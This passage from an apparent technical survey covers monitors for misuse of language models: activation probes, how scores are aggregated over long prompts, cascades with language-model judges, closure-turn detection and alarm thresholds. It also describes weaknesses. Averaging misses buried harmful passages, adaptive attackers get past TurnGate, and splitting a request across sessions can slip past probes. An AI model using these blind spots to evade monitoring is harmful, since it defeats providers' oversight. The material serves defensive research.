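Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens. A harmful passage of 200 consecutive tokens scores +10 per token, and every other token scores −1. The mean score is (200 × 10 − 899,800) / 900,000, or about −1, so the passage barely changes it. The table compares this prompt with a harmless one of the same length in which one stray token scores +10.

| Rule | Harmful passage of 200 tokens | One stray token |
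|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.998 | −1.000 |
| Exponential moving average, *α* = 0.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Maximum | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 10 tokens | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 1, the mean misses the passage, and the maximum and the moving average flag the harmless prompt. Only the rolling means classify both prompts correctly.

With attention weighting, the result depends on the weights the probe has learned. Each harmful token would need about 450 times the weight of a harmless one to raise the weighted average above zero. If the same passage were in a 2,000-token prompt, equal weights would be enough. A probe trained only on short prompts may therefore never learn to weight harmful tokens as heavily as a long prompt requires.

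The maximum has the opposite problem. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time. For 900,000 tokens, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 1 − *e*^(−0.9) ≈ 59%

To bring it back to 0.1%, the provider would have to raise the threshold until only one harmless token in 900 million exceeded it, and the monitor would then probably miss more attacks. Scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so false alarms would cluster and affect fewer prompts than this calculation suggests. Cutting text into windows for a text classifier involves the same trade-off.

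### Tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measured how well these rules work when probes trained on short inputs are applied to long ones. Their probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. For the long test prompts, they surrounded short requests with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful prompts similarly, putting the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

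They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. The "harmless conversations" in the table are discussions of computer security that resemble the attacks but never turn malicious.

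| Monitor | Attacks missed, long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed, conversations | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
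| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 13.11% |

The results on long prompts match the arithmetic. Averaging across tokens missed nearly every attack. In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, attention weighting missed 87.88% of attacks and raised no false alarms, although they describe its weakness on long inputs as over-triggering.

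The 20-head maximum probe finds the highest-scoring token separately for each head and adds the 20 scores. It caught every attack, but it flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.12% of ordinary short ones. Adding tokens to a prompt can raise each maximum but never lower it, so longer prompts tend to get higher totals. A version without the extra heads flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts. Some of the maximum-based probes varied greatly between training runs, so the exact figures may not repeat.

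The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It was trained without long examples, yet it missed only 3.03% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.23% of harmless prompts. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a probe's code, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at rules based on a maximum.

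Training on long inputs also works. It cut the attention-weighted probe's miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the rule itself can handle long prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The weighted error over all tests was 2.38% for the probe trained on long inputs and 2.64% for the selected one, so choosing the rule gave most of the benefit without the expense.

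These long prompts contain the harmful request in one piece, as in the *LongGuard* tests of text classifiers. A ten-token window suits that case, but it can't combine fragments that are thousands of tokens apart unless the model has already connected them in its activations.

The probes tested by Kramár and colleagues made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%) but slightly more than Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%), so the results only partly support their claim that the probes outperform language models. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so roughly matching the language models is already useful. All the monitors did worse on attack requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these requests, and Flash missed 20.65%.

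Conversations remained difficult even though the training data included them. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% but flagged more of the harmless conversations than the probe did. The moving average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, so it had mostly learned to recognise the subject. The false positive rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test set had 61 harmless conversations. At that size, one more flag would change a rate by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between these rates mean little.

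The best rule depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. On their shorter inputs, rules that average over the whole text did better than the maximum and the rolling means. They suggest this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text. A harmful request buried in code can be recognised from a few sentences, so a rule based on the highest-scoring part of the text suits it better.

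### Letting a harmless opening score as harmless

A monitor that stops replies midway needs a score after every token, but training labels usually describe a whole exchange. Suppose a monitor should detect the planning of surprise parties. Two conversations open with the same question about booking a room for thirty people, then one plans a surprise party and the other plans an office dinner. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%, because half of its labels are positive.

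Cunningham and colleagues solved this problem for the probe that forms the first stage of Anthropic's screening system. They average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score *z*ₜ, and then weight the training error at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ / *τ*)

The sum runs over all positions *k* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With *τ* = 1, as in the paper, a position in the opening that scores −4 gets about a three-thousandth of the weight of a later position that scores +4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with little effect on the loss, provided it gives the party plan a high score. In the office dinner conversation, the highest-scoring position gets the most weight, so training strongly penalises even one confident false alarm.

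In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, at the same 0.1% refusal rate as their text classifiers. When the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, it missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it read fewer layers. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

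The test counts an attack as stopped if the score crosses the threshold at any point in the reply. It therefore doesn't show how early the probe reacts, or whether the attacker has already received something useful by then.

### A probe with a memory

The rules in the Gemini and Anthropic systems either retain evidence from a few words or average over everything. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which can learn what to retain. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, built it to monitor its Beam model. The probe takes 5,120 numbers per token from one layer, compresses them to 64 and uses them to update a recurrent state of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 adjustable weights.

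The labels are also unusual. A language model divided each training session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then judged each chunk, given the conversation so far, by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers left the verdict uncertain, it didn't label the chunk. The 52,387 sessions, which came from an automated attacker, real deployments and outside vendors, produced more than a million labelled chunks. Because the labels apply to chunks rather than whole sessions, Iris can learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it when the model refuses.

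Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on 6,282 sessions that it had not seen in training. They set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test sessions, the monitors performed as follows:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
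| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, reading text | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |

Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the text monitor, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, which explains part of the gap, but it still located harm best when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors over a range of thresholds. The two monitors caught almost the same share of harmful sessions, 94.1% for Iris and 92.6% for Kimi K3. Iris's main advantage at this setting is that it finds more of the harmful steps within a session, which matters if the provider wants to block only those steps.

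At a stricter setting that flagged at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, Iris caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%. The text monitors might do better with more computation, since each made only one call per chunk, while Iris learned from labels produced by a model that used several. On single requests outside a session, the text monitors separated harmful from harmless more accurately than Iris when few false alarms were allowed.

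Iris raised few false alarms on ordinary programming. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, it flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. The rate was much higher in the main test because its examples are harder, and many of them involve legitimate security work. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions at the 5% setting, but it read each session as a whole instead of scoring it continuously.

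All the monitors performed worse as the amount of text before a chunk increased. Iris performed best at every length, although only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 preceding tokens, and long sessions may also differ from short ones in content. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92.1% of harmful sessions generated by the automated attacker, but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. As with text classifiers, synthetic conversations seem to be an easier test.

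The security company Gray Swan had separately attacked Beam with an automated agent that adapted to the model's replies. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 succeeded (8.27%). When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts, Iris flagged 1,171 before the model began its answer and another 24 during it. Blocking these would have left 87 successes and lowered the success rate to 0.56%. The 87 included at least one success for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, so a persistent attacker could still have succeeded on some of them. Gray Swan's agent never received feedback from the probe, and an agent that did might find more ways past it.

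OpenAI uses a related kind of probe. Makelov and colleagues published the design in *Training Activation Classifiers for Safety and Alignment* (2026), and according to Alfano and colleagues, it combines attention weighting with decay and learns from one label per turn. Decay presumably makes older tokens count for less. For example, multiplying both running totals by 0.999 after each token would reduce a token's weight to about 37% of its original value after 1,000 more tokens. A long harmless history would dilute new evidence less, but old evidence would fade even if it still mattered. The attention-weighted probe in the table has no decay, so its results don't measure how well OpenAI's version works.

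### The cost of running a probe on live traffic

Running a probe takes almost no computation, but a provider also has to move activations to it and wait for scores. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for this purpose and the difficulties involved. To use hardware efficiently, a server processes tokens from many users together and splits long prompts over several steps. The software has to work out which activations belong to which request and give each request's probe its tokens in the right order. Otherwise, a recurrent state could mix evidence from different people. A decision to stop also takes effect late, typically after the model has produced at least one more token.

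Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors. Users received tokens only after the probe had scored them. When the probe shared one of the four processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but that processor produced no text for users.

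### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Because a probe is cheap and a language model is often more accurate, providers can combine them in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

- If the probe's score is at most *τ*₁, the system allows the request.
- If the score is between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, a language model decides.
- If the score is at least *τ*₂, the system flags the request without asking the language model.

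Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more cases than the optimum made the results worse, because Flash replaced correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

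A cascade can be more accurate than its parts if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and that a combination of probe and text classifier stopped more attacks than a combination of two text classifiers. In Anthropic's final system, an exchange that the probe passes on gets the score

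*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score narrowly outweighs the probe's positive one. McKenzie and colleagues also average the two scores, but send the language model the cases closest to the probe's median score. In their tests, even a language model that was less accurate than the probe could improve the result.

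OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the same order for monitoring the company's internal use of its models, with probes first and a model-based reviewer second.

With this order, if the probe gives a low score to each part of a spread-out request (A, B and C), the language model never reads them together. A provider could send the language model a random sample of low-scoring sessions, or every session in a sensitive field that passes a certain length, but this would give up some of the savings.

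### Accumulated intent or explicit harm?

A probe's score could rise gradually as a person's purpose becomes clearer over several turns that each look harmless, or it could stay low until the person asks for something openly harmful. Both kinds of probe would do well on most of these tests, because the attacks usually become explicit. In Kramár and colleagues' conversations, for example, the attacker starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and ends with openly malicious ones. Their probes also gave one verdict on each complete input, so the results don't show when the evidence became strong enough to flag the attack.

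Cunningham and colleagues train their probe so that it can give a harmless opening a low score even when the exchange later turns harmful. This is sensible for a system that blocks replies, because blocking the opening would also block users who start the same way for harmless reasons. The moving average then gives little weight to scores from more than a sentence or two earlier, so earlier turns can influence such a probe only through the model's own activations.

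Alfano and colleagues compared probes with and without memory. Memory raised the share of harmful chunks caught from 83.3% to 93.1%, but the share of harmful sessions only from 92.7% to 94.1%. Most harmful sessions in the test evidently contain at least one step that a probe can recognise without memory of its own. Memory helps more with the other steps. In one example session, both probes caught the early harmful chunks, but the probe without memory missed four later ones in which the model was helping. The two probes also read different layers, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

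The timing of the first alarm gives some further evidence. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first flag from Iris came:

- before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions (10%)
- during that chunk in 1,586 (56%)
- after it in 795 (28%)
- never in 168 (6%)

At most a tenth of the sessions therefore produced an early warning, and some of those flags were probably chance false alarms or responses to harm missing from the labels.

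Iris also flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. Faulty labels explain part of the difference, because many of the flagged chunks appeared to be harmful when Alfano and colleagues inspected them. The harmless steps in a harmful session are also more likely to concern sensitive subjects. A monitor that carried evidence of harm over from one step to the next would produce a difference like this too.

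Training labels partly determine how well a probe locates harmful steps and how well it identifies harmful sessions. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical recurrent probes with either a label for each chunk or a single label for the whole session. They scored the probes on a measure where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1, counting only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless cases. In one of three such comparisons, the probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.900 for locating harmful requests, and the probe trained with session labels scored 0.641. For identifying harmful sessions, the session-label probe scored slightly higher, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. The other two comparisons showed the same pattern. A provider that wants to review suspicious accounts might therefore need a different probe from one that wants to interrupt a harmful reply.

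None of this shows that a probe can detect pure decomposition, even within one session. Alfano and colleagues count a session as harmful only if at least one of its chunks is labelled harmful. The labelling model read the earlier conversation, so it could have labelled C harmful because A and B came before it. If it labelled all three harmless, the session would count as harmless and any flag would count as an error.

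A more direct experiment would give a recurrent probe the same final request, C, after two different histories, one with A and B and the other with unrelated questions of equal length. If C scored higher after A and B, the experimenters could reset the probe's memory just before C and measure again. Any difference that remained would have to come from the model's own activations, and any that disappeared would come from the probe's memory.

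## When should a monitor step in?

A provider still has to decide when to act on a rising score. The best moment is just before the reply that would turn a set of ordinary answers into a usable plan. Suppose a provider wants to stop people from planning surprise parties. If the monitor steps in when someone asks how to book a room for thirty people, it also stops everyone who is planning an office dinner. If it waits until the model has delivered a complete plan, it is too late to refuse.

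### The reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define this moment precisely. Let *g* be a harmful goal, *h*ₜ₋₁ the conversation so far, *q*ₜ the new user message and *r*ₜ a reply that the model has written but not yet sent. The function Suff equals 1 if all of this together would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 if it would not. The closure turn is

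*t*\* = the first *t* for which Suff(*h*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *g*) = 1

In a harmless conversation, or an attack that never obtains enough, there is no such turn and *t*\* is infinite.

The closure turn, the one that completes a harmful plan, depends on the model's replies as well as the user's questions. If a user asks how to keep thirty people quiet until a door opens, the model might suggest asking them nicely, or it might write a minute-by-minute schedule that completes the plan. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these replies, so it has to block both or allow both.

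The monitor also has to check the reply before the user sees it. Ma and colleagues' THRD judges a reply after sending it and uses the verdict at the next turn, on the grounds that a single partly helpful reply rarely amounts to a complete violation. At the closure turn, that verdict would come too late. Checking first makes the user wait and wastes the computation spent on a blocked reply. Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard has a mode that avoids this waste by deciding before the model replies, but it then aims to detect the first malicious user message, which may come well before closure.

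### Training a monitor to find it

Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, is a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the conversation and the unsent reply and then outputs "pass" or "block". To train it, they needed conversations with a labelled closure turn, so they built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset:

1. An automated attacker receives a harmful goal and explores a tree of possible conversations with a commercial model. If a branch ends in a refusal or a useless answer, it returns to an earlier point and tries another.
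2. After each reply, a judge model decides whether the conversation now contains enough to achieve the goal. If so, the search stops and that turn becomes *t*\*.
3. A different model checks that the conversation is sufficient at *t*\* and was insufficient one turn earlier.

The matched harmless conversations start from legitimate questions that use the same technical vocabulary and continue until the model has answered fully. The dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity and contains 16,000 conversations, 20 from each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting points. Shen and colleagues kept all the conversations from one starting point in the same part of the data, so the goals in the test did not appear in the monitor's training data.

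TurnGate first learned to predict the labels, with more weight on more serious mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing replies before closure and blocking at closure. It was penalised for missing closure, blocking in harmless conversations and blocking too early, but the penalty for an early block was smaller if it came close to closure.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
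|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

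Training on labels for the closure turn clearly helped. The monitor trained on whole-conversation labels missed few attacks, but it stopped 39% of harmless conversations. Reinforcement learning then cut TurnGate's misses by 20 percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute this to more accurate timing, but 13 of those points came from blocking attacks before the closure turn and only 7 from blocking them at it. On average, the early blocks came less than halfway to the closure turn.

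Every trained monitor read the replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading them helps. GPT-5.2 caught more attacks without the replies, but its instructions also differed. It was told to judge the purpose of all the messages together when it didn't see the replies, and only whether the current exchange was harmful when it did.

Blocking a real attack early does no direct harm to an honest user. It counts as a mistake because honest people may ask the same opening questions, and the column for harmless conversations already measures how often they are blocked. A provider that could accept that rate might therefore count TurnGate's early blocks as successes, which would bring the share of attacks stopped to 82.3%. But blocking one in six harmless conversations is too much for a general service, even though these conversations were chosen to be difficult.

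TurnGate also works less well outside the domain it was trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When an attacker adapted to its blocks, the attack success rate rose from 26% after one round to just under 68% after five.

Whether a closure label is accurate depends on what the user already knows. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows most of a procedure may need only one more detail, so their real closure turn comes earlier than the labeled one. A monitor can't observe what a person knew before the conversation began.

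### Measuring time to detection

An agent acting on someone's behalf does harm through its actions, and there may be several good moments to stop it. Pramod and colleagues therefore score monitors against a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the goal. In one run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag anywhere between those messages counts as well timed.

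A monitor can have high recall but poor timing. The sequential monitor, which rereads the whole run and rates the tasks together, had 95.6% recall on split tasks, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful runs. That share was 43.3% for a monitor that read the same text but rated the agent's current action, and 49.5% for extract-and-evaluate, which scores selected quotations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data.

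Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, but many were reasonable. The sequential monitor often flagged the user message just before the agent's first harmful step. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the rates of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found harmful content before 20 of them.

Some measures simply reward speed. *TRACER* (2026), which concerns assistants that fail at ordinary tasks, gives an alarm at turn *t* of a *T*-turn conversation a score of (*T* − *t*) / *T*. Shen and colleagues' main measure gives an early block *t* / *t*\*, and a block at closure full marks. If an attack reaches closure on the last of eight turns, the two measures rank the same alarms in opposite orders:

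| Alarm | Score for speed | Score for closeness to closure |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Turn 8 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding speed makes sense if an alarm leads to an offer of help, but not if it leads to a refusal.

The average turn of detection, another measure in *TRACER*, leaves out missed conversations, so a monitor can look fast by catching only the obvious cases. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that depart from their instructions and measured the share of detected cases in which the alarm came within a set number of steps after the agent went wrong. Its rule-based and semantic detectors differed fourfold on this measure, a gap that did not show up in accuracy, recall or F1. This measure also excludes missed cases, so it has to be read alongside recall.

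### Early warning from the path of a conversation

TurnGate waits until a reply would complete the harm. *PsychoPass*, by Ozmen and Majumdar, asks whether the course of a conversation can give a warning before then. An encoder turns each message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers, which act as coordinates, so the conversation becomes a path through a space where similar messages are close together. A simple classifier then uses features of the path, such as:

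- its total length, and the straight-line distance from start to end
- the average size of its steps, and how much they vary
- whether it returns to places it has already visited
- the longest run over which a coordinate keeps falling or stays level
- whether unusual values come early or late

Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks of up to eight turns each and tried to predict which would succeed. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

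Their first classifiers reached 0.991, but mostly by measuring length. Failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to its first six, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With fewer turns, it fell further:

| Turns available | Path classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
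| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | – |
| 2 | 0.61 | – |

The signal after two turns is weak. Even with six turns, the best version caught 68% of successful attacks and, judging by its precision, also flagged about 40% of failed ones. The six-turn requirement left only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks in the test, so it provides little evidence about attacks that work quickly.

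A more basic limitation is that every conversation was an attack. The classifier distinguishes attacks that will succeed from attacks that will fail, so its false positive rate on honest users is unknown. This also makes the comparison with Llama Guard unfair, because Llama Guard is meant to recognise harmful content, not to predict which attacks will succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest using the path score to adjust the sensitivity of other filters as a conversation progresses. This would be safer than blocking, but it would still need to be tested on harmless conversations.

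### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose every harmful session scores 0.8, nine in ten harmless sessions score 0.1, and the remaining harmless sessions score 0.9. The AUROC is 0.90. But a provider that can accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless sessions has to set its threshold above 0.9, so it catches no attacks.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether activation monitors could predict if an agent would obey a malicious instruction it had just read, planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten, counted an alarm on any attempt as flagging the whole case, and set a threshold intended to flag at most 5% of harmless cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases, though this sample is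 small and slightly below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

On two other tasks, recognising high-stakes inputs and predicting refusals, monitors that combined activations with text reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the same 5% target, they caught 64% and 72% of positive cases, respectively. These monitors could be useful, but a provider couldn't have predicted their recall from their AUROCs.

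A threshold may also fail on new data. In the test with planted instructions, two monitors flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases, although their thresholds were meant to flag at most 10%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce even the smaller excess less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a threshold set on one benchmark led a detector to flag all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample. Another detector flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary conversations when its threshold came from a different benchmark, and 20.0% when it came from a paraphrased version of that benchmark.

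Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose a provider uses the highest score among *m* independent harmless sessions as its threshold. If more than 5% of all harmless sessions would score above some level, the chance that none of the *m* does is less than 0.95^*m*, which falls below 5% when *m* reaches 59. The provider therefore needs 59 sessions to be 95% confident that its false positive rate is at most 5%, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, so his procedure did not set one.

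This calculation limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. Conf-Guard instead provides a guarantee on the share of attacks stopped. If the scores overlap too much, no threshold can meet both targets.

A monitor with an acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also have a much higher rate on one kind of task. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in a workplace chat service, where the rate was 14.3%.

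### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to flag a harmless session by mistake. If each harmless turn has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, of harmless 100-turn sessions.

But errors tend to cluster. Gao notes that if errors aren't independent, the session rate can be anywhere from the per-turn rate to that rate multiplied by the number of turns, which here means from 0.1% to 10%. To guarantee a session rate of 0.1% however the errors cluster, the provider would have to reduce the per-turn rate to 0.001%.

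Setting the threshold on whole sessions is usually better. The provider can record the highest score in each harmless session and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. This accounts for clustering automatically. However, the false positive rate will be higher than planned if the sessions used to set the threshold are much shorter than those in live use.

Statisticians also have tests that allow unlimited checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses one to detect when a model's predictions have become unreliable. After each observation, the test multiplies a running product by a new number. If nothing is wrong, that number's expected value is at most 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the monitoring lasts.

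For a monitor, this number could be how many times more likely a turn's score is in an attack than in a harmless conversation. The monitor would multiply these ratios across turns and, to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1% per session, raise an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. Five turns with a ratio of 4 would be enough, since 4⁵ = 1,024. A turn with a ratio of 0.5 halves the product, so a long harmless opening would delay the alarm.

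*Who Drifted* (2026) shows how much this correction can matter. In a study of systems that evaluate language models, an ordinary test repeated after every observation raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for repeated checks. Using such a test to detect misuse would be harder, because the provider would have to know how scores behave in harmless conversations, given everything said earlier. An honest conversation that gradually becomes more technical could break the provider's assumptions about those scores.

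### Matching the response to the evidence

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *H* the harm that a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of making that response to an honest user. The response is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preventing the harm is worth 50 units, wrongly withholding one reply does 1 unit of damage, and wrongly ending a session does 10. Withholding the reply is justified when *p* is above about 2%, and ending the session when it is above about 17%. If one flag in twelve is correct, or about 8%, the provider should withhold the reply but let the session continue. A monitor might therefore need several thresholds.

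| Response | Cost to an honest user | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for context | A short delay | The request is ambiguous, and the answer would change what help is appropriate |
| Give a safer answer | Some missing detail | The subject is legitimate, but particular details could complete a harmful task |
| Withhold one reply | One lost answer | This reply would probably complete the harm |
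| End the session | Lost work and context | Several turns show a harmful purpose, or the person keeps seeking a reply that the monitor has blocked |
| Send for review | Delay and loss of privacy | The evidence is uncertain, but a mistake in either direction would be serious |

Asking for context helps an honest person explain an unusual request, but it is a weak security check because an attacker can invent an explanation. Asking is most useful when the explanation changes the answer. For example, someone who says they are defending a network may need help recognising an attack rather than carrying one out.

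Under Shen and colleagues' definition, if one detail would make the conversation sufficient for harm, the model can answer more safely by leaving it out and answering the rest. The monitor should then check the revised reply, because a partial refusal can still help an attacker. Shen and colleagues tested only passing and blocking, but they note that their approach could also support removing details, offering alternatives and asking questions. *TRACE* describes a system that already does more than block. It weighs competing explanations of what the user wants, chooses an action and writes a reply to suit the inferred intent.

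Withholding a single reply requires evidence about that reply, not just about the person. Alfano and colleagues found that their monitor detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful help from the model, although the gap was smaller at a less strict threshold. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, on most models, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused its first harmful step. If the model is already refusing, blocking its reply protects no one, though the attempt may still be worth recording.

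Ending a session discards everything the person has done in it, so a monitor should rarely end one because of a single high score. Doing so also offers limited protection, because the person can start a new session unless the provider acts against the account.

Human reviewers can weigh evidence that a score leaves out, but they are slow and their capacity is limited. If a service with a million sessions a day sent 1% of them for review, its staff would have to read 10,000 sessions a day. Gao's study did not measure the burden of reviews or wrongful blocks, so it can't show how many alarms a provider could tolerate. Review can't undo a harmful chat answer that has already been delivered. It is more useful when an agent can pause before an irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting files, and wait for a person to approve it.

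## How can a monitor connect requests made in separate sessions or accounts?

The parts of a harmful request may arrive in different sessions or from different accounts, mixed in with millions of unrelated requests. A monitor must then identify which parts belong together before it can act on the combined request.

### Why a monitor needs a memory

Brown and colleagues argued for such monitors in 2025, using a benchmark of tasks that an attacker would have a reason to split. They argued that older tests could not show whether splitting requests helped attackers. Weak open models could complete most of the harmful tasks in those tests, so an attacker didn't need a better-guarded model. The guarded models didn't refuse the harder tests, so an attacker had no reason to split those requests either. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading multiple-choice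 test of hazardous knowledge.

Brown and colleagues therefore wanted questions that a weak model gets wrong, a guarded model refuses and a strong model can answer. They produced them in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
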